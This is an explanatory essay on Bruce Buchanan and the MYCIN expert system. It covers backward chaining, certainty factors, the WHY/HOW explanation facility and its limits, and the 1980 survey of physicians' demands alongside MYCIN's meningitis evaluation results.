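# Bruce Buchanan on explanation in expert systems, and what physicians required of them

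## What was MYCIN, and why did Buchanan want it to explain itself?

MYCIN was a computer program that advised physicians on which drugs to give patients with severe infections. Researchers at Stanford University began work on it in the spring of 1972 and spent about a decade on it and its descendants. It is among the best-known early expert systems, which are programs that solve problems in a narrow field using knowledge collected from human experts. MYCIN was a consultation program, an expert system that asks its user about a case and then gives advice on it. The user could also ask why it had requested a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion. Bruce Buchanan, who led the project with Edward Shortliffe, came to treat the ability to answer such questions as part of what makes a program an expert system.

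Buchanan came to computing from philosophy. The IT History Society lists a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Ohio Wesleyan University in 1961 and a doctorate in philosophy from Michigan State University in 1966. At Stanford he joined the work on DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of an unknown organic molecule from the fragments it left in a mass spectrometer. Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum (1969), in *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference*, treated that task as a problem of scientific induction, in which the goal is to find the most plausible hypothesis given the data. He was still at Stanford in March 1984, when he and Shortliffe signed the *Preface* to *Rule-Based Expert Systems*, their book collecting and reassessing the MYCIN work. He later moved to the University of Pittsburgh, where *Bruce Buchanan's Home Page* gives his title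 as professor of computer science, philosophy and medicine.

### The program

The Stanford group first planned to build a monitor that would flag bad antibiotic prescriptions. Stanley Cohen, the medical school's chief of clinical pharmacology, already had a similar system that warned of dangerous drug interactions, and he planned the new one with Buchanan and Shortliffe, who was then a medical student. Buchanan and Shortliffe write in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the book's opening chapter, that the group soon saw that the monitor would itself have to be an expert on antibiotics and would need data from three separate hospital computers. The same expertise could be used for consultations if a physician typed in the data, and then nobody would have to link the computers. The group therefore changed the plan to a system that physicians would consult for advice at a terminal.

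There was good reason to think physicians needed help prescribing antimicrobial drugs. The chapter cites a 1972 study by Roberts and Visconti of 340 patients receiving these drugs in a 500-bed community hospital. A panel of physicians and pharmacists judged 13 percent of the treatment decisions rational and 66 percent clearly irrational.

Choosing a drug involves four decisions. The physician has to judge whether the patient has a significant infection, work out which organism is causing it, list the drugs that might work, and pick the best one for this patient, given factors such as allergies, age and kidney function. A laboratory usually needs 24 to 48 hours or more to identify an organism, and a very sick patient cannot wait that long, so the physician must reason from early and partial evidence. MYCIN also worked from such evidence, and recommended drugs to cover the most likely and most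 dangerous candidates on a list of 120 organisms.

Most of MYCIN's medical knowledge was held in about 450 rules, IF-THEN statements linking evidence to a conclusion. Roughly 1,000 further facts were stored in tables. Medical specialists supplied the content of the rules, and a separate part of the program, the inference engine, applied them. This separation later made explanation fairly easy, because each rule was a self-contained piece of medical knowledge that the program could look up and print. That is much harder to do when the knowledge is scattered through ordinary program code.

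MYCIN applied its rules by backward chaining. It started from a goal, found the rules that could establish that goal, and worked back from them to the facts they required. Two invented rules, much simpler than MYCIN's own, show the order of events:

- **Rule 1:** IF the infection is significant, THEN the patient needs an antibiotic.
- **Rule 2:** IF the same organism grew in several blood samples, THEN the infection is significant.

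Suppose the goal is to find out whether the patient needs an antibiotic. The program looks for rules that reach a conclusion on that point and finds Rule 1. To use it, the program must establish whether the infection is significant, so that becomes the new goal, and it finds Rule 2. Rule 2 depends on the blood samples. No rule reaches a conclusion about those, so the program asks the physician. If the answer is yes, Rule 2 establishes that the infection is significant, and Rule 1 then establishes that the patient needs treatment. Forward chaining would make the same two inferences, but it would start from the blood samples and draw whatever conclusions followed. A backward-chaining program asks the physician each question because it needs the answer to apply a rule, and it is trying that rule in order to reach a goal.

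Few medical rules hold without exception, so each carried a certainty factor, a number from -1 to 1 for how strongly the evidence counts against or for the conclusion. The group asked its medical experts how much more strongly they believed a conclusion once they knew the evidence. If the experts' answers had been pure probabilities, the factor for favorable evidence would have approximated

(P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)),

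where h is the conclusion and e the evidence. This is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. Evidence that raises the probability of a conclusion from 0.2 to 0.6 cuts the doubt from 0.8 to 0.4, so its factor is 0.5.

In practice, MYCIN's certainty factors were not pure probabilities, because they combined the likelihood of, say, a streptococcal infection with the risk of failing to treat one. A physician who saw a factor of 0.7 attached to a rule could not separate the two. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the concluding chapter of the 1984 book, Buchanan and Shortliffe concede that their attempt to derive the factors from probability theory was flawed. The factors were also rough, and the experts never needed more than four or five degrees of strength. If the evidence for a condition in a rule did not rise above 0.2, the program skipped the rest of that rule, which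 spared the physician some questions in a consultation that usually ran to 50 or 60.

### How explanation became a goal

Before MYCIN, AI researchers had little reason to make programs justify their conclusions, because the programs' users were mostly their developers. One part of DENDRAL could show where a predicted data point came from, but its developers used that feature only for debugging. A chemist gave DENDRAL a set of constraints and received the solutions. Buchanan and Shortliffe call this the "hired gun" model of interaction.

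Their accounts of when explanation became a goal of MYCIN do not quite agree. In the concluding chapter they write that they tried "from the start" to give physicians a view of the program's knowledge and reasoning. But in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the chapter that introduces the book's section on the subject, they say it would be misleading to call explanation a primary focus of the original conception, and that they cannot recall when anyone first put the idea into words. The second account is more believable because it comes with a detailed history. Still, the group did care about understandable reasoning early in the project. They had first considered storing MYCIN's medical knowledge as a network of linked facts, on the model of SCHOLAR, a program that answered questions about South American geography. They chose rules partly because Cohen and Stanton Axline, the infectious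 disease physician who worked with him, could follow a chain of rules and criticize it.

MYCIN's first explanation command, RULE, was a debugging aid. Shortliffe added it to display the rule MYCIN was evaluating when it asked a question. The display was in LISP, the system's programming language, so it was useful only to programmers. At the weekly research meetings, the group recognized that the same display in English would give a physician at least a partial justification for the question. They attached an English translation to each clinical term and function in the rules, and the program assembled its sentences from these translations. This was the only explanation MYCIN could offer when the first journal article about it appeared in 1973.

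In the same year Anthony Gorry, who worked on medical programs at MIT, published an essay that Buchanan and Shortliffe describe as a landmark. Gorry's group had built a program that used decision analysis, the formal weighing of probabilities and outcomes, to advise on acute kidney failure. It made good decisions, but Gorry was dissatisfied. He argued that decision analysis worked once someone had reduced a problem to a small, well-defined choice, but that it could not be the sole basis of a program for clinicians. He hoped AI methods would do better, and he named three problems for them: identifying the right concepts, developing a language for them, and explanation. If experts were to use and improve a program directly, he wrote, "it must be able to explain the reasons for its actions", and in terms a physician could understand. It had to identify the steps and facts in a deduction so that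 the expert could correct them, and let the user easily find out what knowledge it contained about a subject.

Gorry was writing about experts who would help build the program. The Stanford group extended his point to the physicians who would eventually take its advice, relying by their own account on intuition. They thought it obvious that physicians would accept a program more readily if they could see its reasoning, and they did not survey physicians on the question until nearly ten years later. Gorry's essay immediately showed them that RULE was inadequate, because it displayed one rule without showing where that rule led or how the program had established the facts in it. In October 1973, the group's first grant application listed "interactive explanation capabilities" as one of three goals, alongside the consultation program itself and a means for specialists to teach it new rules.

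Over the next two years explanation became a major part of the research. Randall Davis, a graduate student who had come to the project from work on computer vision, renamed the command WHY and gave the program a history tree, a record of the goals it had pursued and the rules and questions it had used for each. A physician could now type WHY several times to trace the reasoning from the current question up to the overall goal of the consultation. Davis also added HOW, which went down the other branches. Shortliffe wrote a way for users to ask questions in ordinary English at the end of a session. He had taken a course in computational linguistics and knew that handling English fully was too much for one part of a dissertation, so he relied on keywords and the limited vocabulary of infectious disease. Carlisle Scott, the project's first full-time employee, refined and extended the question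 answering with help from William Clancey, a doctoral student. Clancey also worked on converting the part of MYCIN that chose drugs from program code into rules, so that the explanation commands could cover it. Scott, Clancey, Davis and Shortliffe published the standard description of the facility in 1977. Buchanan was not a coauthor, and his contribution is easier to see in the argument for having such a facility.

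### The argument from responsibility

In *Research on Expert Systems* (1981), which grew out of a lecture in Amsterdam the previous summer, Buchanan named three features that distinguish expert systems from other AI programs: utility, performance and transparency. Utility means working on a problem that matters, such as finding the structure of a molecule, rather than a puzzle like the Tower of Hanoi. Buchanan ranked utility last and conceded that it might be little more than a personal bias. He called high performance the hallmark of the field. Transparency means that people who know the problem can understand what the program does, though the program need not copy an expert's psychology.

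The requirement excludes some very good programs. Buchanan's example was statistical pattern recognition, which performed well on many important problems. He thought that retracing the algebra of Bayes' theorem, the formula such programs use to update probabilities, offered little insight, so by his definition they were not expert systems, however accurate. When he and Shortliffe redefined the term in 1984, they kept understandability, dropped utility, and added flexibility, the capacity to take in new knowledge easily.

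A definition does not show that anyone needs the thing it defines. For that, Buchanan had a short argument in the same paper, which runs roughly like this:

1. The users of an expert system cannot know or understand the whole program.
2. They come to it for advice on their own problem, and they will act on the advice.
3. In many cases they are responsible for those actions.
4. They therefore need to be able to understand the rational basis of the program's decisions.

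To get from the third step to the conclusion, the argument needs the premise that people should not act on advice they will have to answer for unless they understand its basis. Buchanan and Shortliffe supplied this premise in 1984, using medicine as the example. They argued that because physicians are morally and legally responsible for the consequences of their actions, they must understand why a consultant's recommendations are appropriate. Buchanan and Shortliffe cited well-established legal guidelines against prescribing a drug without understanding why it suits the patient, and wrote that a physician who does not understand the alternative causes and treatments may be legally negligent.

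Physicians might not need a program to explain itself if it had a good enough record. They prescribe plenty of drugs because clinical trials show that they work, sometimes with only a vague idea of the mechanism, and this isn't considered irresponsible. Buchanan came close to this view when he wrote that AI researchers would need their own equivalents of rat studies and clinical trials to convince outsiders. He reported one such trial, in which eight outside experts rated treatment recommendations for ten meningitis cases as acceptable or unacceptable, without knowing whether a computer had produced any of them. MYCIN's recommendations got 52 acceptable ratings out of a possible 80. The five Stanford faculty members got between 34 and 50, the treatment the patients had actually received got 46, and a student got 24.

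One answer is that a record covers only the cases in the trial, and the physician is treating a different patient. Buchanan noted in the same paper that expert systems had little knowledge of their own scope and gave users little guidance on whether a new problem fell within it. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, once told MYCIN that a culture from a male patient had come from amniotic fluid, the fluid that surrounds a fetus, and the program accepted it. When a program cannot recognize such an error, the user has to catch it, which is easier with some view of the program's reasoning. This seems a stronger defense of Buchanan's conclusion than the appeal to the law, because a physician could satisfy the legal duty by understanding why a drug is appropriate, and a textbook or a colleague might be enough for that.

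### Acceptance and judgment

By 1984 Buchanan and Shortliffe had a longer list of purposes. In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* they give five overlapping reasons for wanting an expert system to explain its reasoning:

- **Understanding.** Builders and users both need to know what is in the system in order to maintain it and use it well.
- **Debugging.** People build a collection of rules a little at a time, and they need to see what each addition does. This was Shortliffe's original reason for RULE.
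- **Education.** Users who feel they learn something from a consultation are likely to come back.
- **Acceptance.** Potential users and managers who have followed the reasoning on several test cases, and found it reasonable, will be more likely to trust the conclusions on new ones.
- **Persuasion.** Users who will have to take responsibility for acting on a conclusion sometimes need convincing that it is correct.

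The case for explanation combines two different claims. The first is that physicians will use the program only if it explains itself. Buchanan and Shortliffe state this as the working assumption of the whole project in *Major Lessons from This Work*, writing that physicians would not seek advice from an "unexaminable source of expertise". Part of the reason they give is professional pride, since professionals tend to believe they are right until someone gives them reason to think otherwise. The second claim is that physicians can tell good advice from bad if they can see the steps and facts behind it. Gorry had this claim in mind when he wanted experts to be able to correct a deduction. The argument from responsibility also depends on it, because a physician who merely feels reassured has not understood the advice.

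Buchanan and Shortliffe treated acceptance and judgment as parts of one argument. The two mostly go together when a program is nearly always right, but not when it is wrong. A clear explanation of a bad recommendation might expose the faulty rule, so that the physician rightly rejects the advice and acceptance falls. Or it might persuade the physician to follow the bad advice. Asking physicians what they want from a computer can test only the claim about acceptance. Testing the claim about judgment requires giving physicians both right and wrong advice, with and without explanations, and counting how often they follow each.

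## How did WHY and HOW work, and what could they not explain?

MYCIN explained itself by printing its rules in English and looking up how it had used them. Nobody wrote the explanations in advance. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, explains that the program needed a way to translate any rule, including rules that specialists had just added, and a history tree of what it had done.

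### Turning a rule into English

The Stanford group wrote MYCIN's rules using a library of 60 basic functions. One of these, SAME, tests whether something has a particular value. In Rule 009, the clause `(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)` tests whether an organism is gram-negative, which a laboratory finds out by staining it with dye. Each function had a template with blanks, which the program filled with English phrases for the items in the clause. Shortliffe lists some of these phrases in *Details of the Consultation System*. The phrase for an organism's identity was "the identity of *", and the program replaced the asterisk with the organism's name. It translated the clause from Rule 009 into the stiff but readable sentence "The gram stain of the organism is gramneg".

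The number of rules more than doubled between 1975 and 1978, and no one had to write an explanation for a new rule that used the standard functions. The templates also let the program search its rules. To find rules that could identify an organism as *Neisseria*, it took a stored list of all the rules about identity and kept those with *Neisseria* in the conclusion slot.

The usual alternative was canned text, which a programmer writes in advance and attaches to each part of a program. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, points out that if someone changes the code but not the text, the explanation may no longer match what the program does. MYCIN did not have this problem with its rules, because it printed the same rule that it ran. The printed rule was a faithful explanation, meaning one that reports the process that produced the output.

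Answers about the inference engine were less certain to be accurate, because MYCIN could not read the engine's code. Scott and colleagues instead built their own knowledge of the engine into the routines that answered questions, so the answers were accurate only if the programmers had described the engine correctly.

### Moving through the history tree

Each node in the history tree stood for a goal, such as finding the identity of an organism. The program recorded there whether it had asked the physician, which rules it had tried, and why any of them had failed. When a rule led to a new goal, the program added a node for it below the current one. The program answered WHY by moving up the tree and HOW by moving down it.

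Scott and colleagues print part of a consultation in which MYCIN asks its fifteenth question, whether the patient caught the infection in the hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN first states how it interprets the question, since "why" could mean several things. It then answers that the information will help determine the category of the organism, and displays Rule 037, separating the conditions already established from the one still open. It has established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If, in addition, the patient did not catch the infection in the hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

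A physician who still wonders why the category matters can type WHY again. MYCIN then moves up one level and displays Rule 003, which uses the category to identify the organism. MYCIN has already established that the blood culture came from a sterile source. If the organism matches a member of the category on certain listed properties, there is strong evidence (0.9) that it is that member.

MYCIN numbers each line of these answers so that the physician can ask about any of them. The physician can type HOW 1.3 to ask how MYCIN concluded that the organism is facultative. MYCIN replies that it used Rule 027, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (unable to grow in oxygen). If the physician types HOW 1.1 to ask about the gram stain, MYCIN replies "You said so" and refers to question 11. There is no rule to display because the physician typed in the result.

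That last reply may be the most useful of the four to a physician who doubts the advice. It separates what the program inferred from what someone told it, so a physician who had mistyped a laboratory result could find the mistake. The main drawback was that each command usually showed only one rule, so the physician had to piece the whole argument together. Users could add a number to WHY to get several steps at once, but Wallis and Shortliffe report in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* that people seldom did this.

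### Answering questions in English

WHY and HOW worked only while MYCIN was asking for information. For other questions, during or after the consultation, physicians could use the question answerer. It replaced each word with a standard synonym from a dictionary of about 1,400 words, then compared the result with about 50 patterns to identify the type of question. It used the remaining words to guess which facts the question was about. For example, "PMN" is a type of white blood cell that laboratories count in both blood and spinal fluid, and the program considered the spinal fluid count only if "CSF" also appeared in the question. A routine for that type of question then looked up the answer and put it into a template. To ask about a particular patient, the physician had to use MYCIN's own labels, such as ORGANISM-1.

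Questions about why MYCIN had *not* concluded something took more work, because the history tree had no entry for a conclusion the program never reached. MYCIN had to find every rule that could have led to that conclusion and check what had stopped each one. In an example from Scott and colleagues, a physician asks why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus. Only Rule 033 could have identified it, and that rule requires a round organism. The organism was already recorded as not round, so MYCIN never tried the rule. When the physician asks about the shape, MYCIN's reply is that the organism is definitely a rod, which excludes every other shape.

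MYCIN sometimes did not use a rule because doing so would have made its reasoning circular. When a user asked about Rule 112, MYCIN could print the whole loop. The rule required the organism's identity to determine its category, but MYCIN was determining the category only as a step toward the identity.

The question answerer could also show how evidence had built up. When a physician asked how MYCIN knew that an organism was *E. coli*, it listed three rules with the total certainty after each: 0.47 after Rule 021, 0.55 after Rule 084 and 0.74 after Rule 003. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the 1984 book, gives the formula for combining two pieces of favorable evidence:

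X + Y(1 − X)

Here X is the certainty so far and Y is the strength of the new evidence, which removes a fraction Y of the remaining doubt. MYCIN displayed only the totals, but we can work out roughly what the second and third rules contributed:

- Rule 084 added evidence of about 0.15, since 0.47 + 0.15 × 0.53 ≈ 0.55.
- Rule 003 added evidence of about 0.42, since 0.55 + 0.42 × 0.45 ≈ 0.74.

Rule 003 gives its conclusion a certainty factor of 0.9 only when its conditions are certain. MYCIN multiplied 0.9 by the certainty of the conditions, which must have been slightly below 0.5 in this case. The physician would have had to ask more questions to learn this.

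The same answer mentions that the physician had earlier entered *E. coli* as a possibility with a certainty of 0.3, but it does not show at what point MYCIN counted this toward the total. If MYCIN counted it first, Rule 021 contributed only about 0.24, and part of the program's final certainty came from the physician's own guess.

MYCIN's arithmetic also had problems. Eight or nine favorable rules could bring the certainty of a conclusion to about 0.999, but in the original scheme a single contrary rule of strength 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199, just under the program's threshold of 0.2. Bill van Melle, a member of the group, changed the formula for conflicting evidence in about 1977, and the same case then came out at about 0.99. The formula for favorable evidence did not change. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that the original definition of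 the factors was inconsistent with the functions that combined them. MYCIN could show a physician how it had reached 0.74, but it could not justify its method of combining evidence.

### What the rules left out

William Clancey joined the project in January 1975 and soon came across a MYCIN rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a child under eight. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls that he knew what all the words meant but not why the rule was correct. In April 1975 he wrote an essay asking why the rule was so difficult to understand.

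The reason for the rule is that tetracycline is deposited in growing bones and permanently discolors the teeth. Clancey uses the rule in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* to show what MYCIN lacked. The program did not contain this reason and could follow the rule without it. If a physician asked for an explanation, MYCIN could only print the rule.

Knowing the reason for a rule can matter a great deal when the rule gives the wrong answer. Clancey imagines a child whose infection might be fatal. Stained teeth matter much less than the child's life, so a physician who knows the reason for the rule can decide to break it. Someone who knows only the rule can't tell whether it prevents a cosmetic problem or a death.

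Clancey used the term "support knowledge" for this missing material, the causes or facts that make a rule correct. Some rules need little of it. MYCIN's rule that a male patient is not pregnant needs only the explanation that this is a fact about the world. Rules that depend on a cause are harder to explain, partly because there is no obvious place to stop. An account of tetracycline, for example, soon gets into chemical bonding. The group could not simply ask the experts for the reasons either. Clancey found that physicians often could not justify rules they believed and followed, or did so slowly and tentatively.

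A justification can also be satisfying but false. Medical students had long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Clancey writes that research had discredited this explanation, but that it still helped students remember the rule. MYCIN's explanations, by contrast, were accurate but often unsatisfying.

Rule 543, the steroids rule, has a second kind of gap. It applies when four conditions hold:

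1. The patient has meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The infection is bacterial.
4. The patient is receiving corticosteroids.

The rule then suggests *E. coli* and two other organisms. Its support knowledge is that steroids weaken the immune system, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection. MYCIN also could not explain why it established that the patient had meningitis before asking whether the infection was bacterial. It did so because the rule's author had put the conditions in that order.

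The author chose this order because bacterial meningitis is one kind of meningitis, and it makes sense to settle the general diagnosis before the specific one. Clancey distinguishes structural knowledge from strategic knowledge. Structural knowledge is how diseases, organisms and symptoms are grouped, such as the fact that meningitis can be bacterial or viral. Strategic knowledge is the plan for what to consider next, such as working from the general to the specific. The order of the conditions made MYCIN behave as if it had both, but neither was recorded where the explanation commands could access it. The program did not even contain the statement that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

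In other cases there was no reason to find. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which depended only on when someone had entered them. It therefore considered alcoholism, in Rule 535, before steroids, in Rule 543. If a physician had asked why, a truthful answer would have been that Rule 535 was entered first. Better explanations could not have fixed this, because the program had no plan at that point in its reasoning.

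Davis noted in 1976 that MYCIN lacked justifications for its rules and knowledge about planning. How much this mattered became clear when Clancey built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. He had expected reusing the explanation facility to be fairly simple, and was surprised by how little it could do for a student. An experienced physician who sees the steroids rule can probably fill in the part about the immune system from memory, but a student often can't. The student also has to solve the next case alone, and so needs a plan for deciding what to ask as well as a list of the rules MYCIN used.

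MYCIN's explanations had other problems besides support knowledge. Members of the project reviewed examples of poor answers in a seminar series in 1979 and 1980. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* reports that MYCIN treated each question separately from earlier ones and often misinterpreted what the user wanted to know. Some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user already knew or on the preceding dialogue.

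MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands reported its steps faithfully but often could not justify them. This was a serious limitation if, as Buchanan argued, users need to understand the rational basis of a program's decisions. Whether physicians could get that basis from the steps depended on how much medicine they already knew.

### Attempts to supply the missing knowledge

Clancey's own answer was NEOMYCIN, a new version of MYCIN that separated the medical facts from the plan for using them. It had an explicit classification of diseases, and general rules such as "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them." The program could apply that rule to any disease by looking up which causes were labeled unusual. This separation made it possible to explain the plan as well as the individual steps. Reorganizing the knowledge took many hours with the people who had written the original rules. Clancey acknowledges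 that the old problem recurred in NEOMYCIN's general rules, because their order reflected an unstated strategy.

Jerold Wallis and Shortliffe's *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems* (1981) addresses a different problem, which is that students and specialists need different explanations. Their prototype stored chains of causes and gave each concept in a chain one score for complexity and another for importance. Users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. One chain led from hyperparathyroidism, an overactive gland in the neck, to kidney stones. The program told a user at level 3 that the condition raises calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. A user at level 6 also got steps about the breakdown of bone and calcium in the urine. The program would have left out high blood calcium as too simple for the level 6 user, but kept it because its importance score was high enough.

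The prototype could also explain why a conclusion was uncertain. When asked why the substance bilirubin in the fluid around a fetus suggests that the fetus's blood cells are breaking down, it described the cause and then listed other things that could produce the same result. This helps someone decide whether to believe the conclusion. However, the system's builders had to assign all the scores by hand. The prototype also still relied partly on canned text, which they wrote where they chose not to spell out a cause in steps.

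William Swartout's XPLAIN went further in connecting the justification to the program. Swartout started from an MIT program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. Gorry, whose essay had influenced the MYCIN group, had helped build it. The program could translate its own code into English, but much of the result described bookkeeping. If a physician asked why it needed the blood calcium level, it replied that it was checking sensitivity due to calcium. Swartout compares such a program to a cook who can bake a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder. The programmer had needed the reasons to write the program, which could run without them.

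Swartout's solution was to have a computer write the program and record how it did so. He gave it a set of medical facts and some general principles. One principle was roughly that if a patient's condition and a drug can both cause the same dangerous effect, the patient should get less of the drug. The computer searched the facts for conditions that fit, found low potassium and high calcium, and wrote the steps to check for each. When a physician asked why the finished program needed the potassium level, the program could use this record to explain that low potassium and digitalis can both lead to a dangerous heart rhythm, so it would reduce the dose if potassium was low.

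This was a real justification, and a faithful one, because the facts it cited had produced the code. But it depended on those facts being right, and XPLAIN had recreated only major portions of the original digitalis program. When Swartout let medical students and fellows try the older program in 1979, some were confused about what its questions meant, a problem XPLAIN did not address. One did not know whether "stable" kidney function could include function that was stable but abnormal.

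In 1993, Clancey still defended the distinction between strategy, structure and support. But he no longer thought of a justification as an objective record of why a rule is correct, since people can give many reasons for or against a rule as circumstances change. He also wrote that if he were starting again, he would give students MYCIN itself before building GUIDON, and challenge them to find new cases in the clinic on which it failed and explain why.

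## What did physicians say they required, and was explanation enough?

Through the 1970s the Stanford group had only its intuition that physicians would insist on explanations, and it did not ask any until 1980. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, report that 146 physicians rated the ability to explain decisions as the most important of 15 things they might demand of a computer consultant. By then the group had stopped developing MYCIN. The program could explain its decisions and its advice was good, but its developers expected physicians to find it too slow and awkward to use.

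### The survey

In August 1980 Stanford hosted an annual workshop on AI in medicine, and the group organized a two-day tutorial alongside it for local physicians. Buchanan and Shortliffe write in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the 1984 book, that they had thought about surveying physicians for several years but lacked the time and money to do it well. Now they could survey the physicians at the tutorial, with funding from the Henry J. Kaiser Family Foundation. Randy Teach, a doctoral student in educational psychology who joined the project that summer, knew how to design the survey and analyze the results.

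Teach and Shortliffe mailed the questionnaire to everyone registered for the tutorial, about a month before it began. They got answers from 85 physicians, 90 percent of those registered. For comparison, they sent it to 149 physicians chosen at random from Stanford's medical faculty and affiliated doctors practicing nearby, and 61 (41 percent) replied. Academics and private practitioners each made up a little under half of the combined group, and the rest were hospital trainees. Almost half had no experience with computers.

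The questionnaire had three scales. The first measured acceptance of eight real or imagined uses of computers in medicine, from keeping records to standing in for physicians where there were too few. The average physician accepted 5.5 of the eight. Surgeons accepted fewer (4.35) than physicians in fields such as internal medicine and pediatrics (6.03). Physicians were more likely to accept uses that helped them than uses that took over their work.

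The second scale measured what effects physicians expected consultation programs to have. They thought it slightly more likely than not that the programs would increase government control of medicine, raise costs, and be blamed by patients for errors. Of the 17 effects listed, they thought wasting physicians' time was the least likely.

The third scale measured what respondents thought such programs should be able to do. They rated 15 statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and Teach and Shortliffe scored these ratings from -2 to 2. The standard deviation in the table measures how much the physicians' answers varied.

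| A consultation program should... | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 | 0.80 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 | 0.81 |
| show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| make tests and treatments more cost-efficient | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| learn automatically from medical experts | 0.84 | 1.02 |
| show common sense | 0.75 | 1.20 |
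| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 | 1.16 |
| not reduce the need for specialists | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| take little effort to learn or use | 0.35 | 1.20 |
| respond to voice commands instead of typing | 0.26 | 1.23 |
| not reduce the need for paraprofessionals | 0.26 | 1.06 |
| greatly reduce what physicians must learn and remember | -0.08 | 1.34 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | -0.25 | 1.33 |
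| never make an incorrect diagnosis | -0.45 | 1.31 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | -0.80 | 1.13 |

Half of those who attended the tutorial filled in the questionnaire again at the end. Their average demand had risen from 0.44 to 0.72, though the order of the items was the same. Teach and Shortliffe took this as a sign that physicians were serious about their demands. But people who had just spent two days listening to researchers describe what these programs ought to do would likely demand more anyway. The tutorial did not significantly change how many of the eight uses they accepted.

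Teach and Shortliffe first recommended that developers disturb clinical practice as little as possible, ideally by having the program replace something physicians already did. They then asked for more research on explanation, common sense, knowledge that is easy to update, and ease of use. They wrote that an explanation should be "understandable and persuasive", and preferably suited to what the user already knows. They also advised developers not to aim for perfect accuracy, and warned that a single shortcoming could make an otherwise good system unacceptable.

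### What the ratings show

The physicians liked the idea of a program that explains itself. Explanation had the highest average of the 15 items and the smallest spread. Its lead over the second item, 0.28, is about three times the standard error of that difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The tutorial can't have produced the result, because the registrants answered before they attended.

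Whether physicians valued explanation above accuracy is much less clear. The two items on accuracy concerned whether a program should *never* make a mistake. A physician could care most about accuracy and still disagree, since no human consultant meets that standard. No item covered whether a program should be as accurate as a specialist. Answers to the accuracy items also varied widely. The item on treatment errors had an average of -0.25 and a standard deviation of 1.33, which is possible only if at least 16 percent of the physicians agreed that a program should never make such an error. The real share was probably higher.

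Teach and Shortliffe wrote that it was clear that "physicians will reject a system that dogmatically offers advice", even one with impressive accuracy. That may be true, but their questionnaire didn't test it, because physicians rated each feature separately and never had to give up one to get another. To support the claim, it would have needed to offer a choice, such as between a program that is right 90 percent of the time without explanation and one that is right 80 percent of the time with it.

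Physicians may also have given high ratings more out of enthusiasm than to set a condition for using a program. Those who demanded more tended to accept slightly more of the eight uses, with a correlation of about 0.27.

The survey also doesn't show what the physicians meant by an explanation. They might have wanted the rule the program had applied, the medical reason behind the rule, or a reference to a published study. MYCIN could usually give only the rule, so a physician who strongly agreed that programs should explain their decisions might still have been disappointed by its answer to WHY. Teach later ran an experiment on how physicians explain their reasoning to one another, partly because so little had been published on the subject.

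It is also unclear how far the results apply beyond Stanford. More than half of the respondents had signed up for a course on medical computing, and 59 percent of the comparison group did not reply. In a footnote, Teach and Shortliffe say they cannot generalize with certainty to physicians across the country, but on the next page they say there is no reason to think a national survey would give markedly different results. The footnote is safer to rely on, especially since they worried that private practitioners, the intended users of many of these programs, had less favorable expectations than academics.

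Other chapters of the 1984 book overstate the findings. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* refers to a survey of 200 physicians that found "high-quality" explanation to be the most important requirement. The study reports responses from 175 people, 146 of them physicians, and the question about explanation did not mention quality. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, Buchanan and Shortliffe write that the survey confirmed their impression that explanations are necessary for acceptance, but it showed only that physicians said they wanted explanations.

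### How good was MYCIN's advice?

If physicians had rejected MYCIN because its advice was poor, we could learn little about explanation from its history, so the group needed a fair measure of the advice. In each of two early evaluations, experts who knew they were judging a computer approved about 75 percent of MYCIN's recommendations. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, also from the 1984 book, the group was disappointed because it had hoped for at least 90 percent. But nobody knew how a human specialist would have scored, and some evaluators seemed to hold the computer to a stricter standard. One commented that it lacked an adequate sense of how sick the patient was.

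The third evaluation, the meningitis trial that Buchanan cited in 1981, dealt with both problems. Yu, Fagan and colleagues, including Buchanan, describe it in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital, making sure they included tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment each patient had actually received counted as a tenth prescription.

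The eight outside specialists wrote down what they would have prescribed, then rated the ten prescriptions, which came in random order and a standard format. They rated each one as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. Yu and colleagues treated the first two ratings as acceptable. They also counted the cases in which at least five of the eight specialists found the prescription acceptable, and the cases in which the prescription would not have covered a treatable organism that the patient turned out to have.

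| Source of the prescriptions | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to a majority (of 10) | Cases with a treatable organism missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty members, average | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

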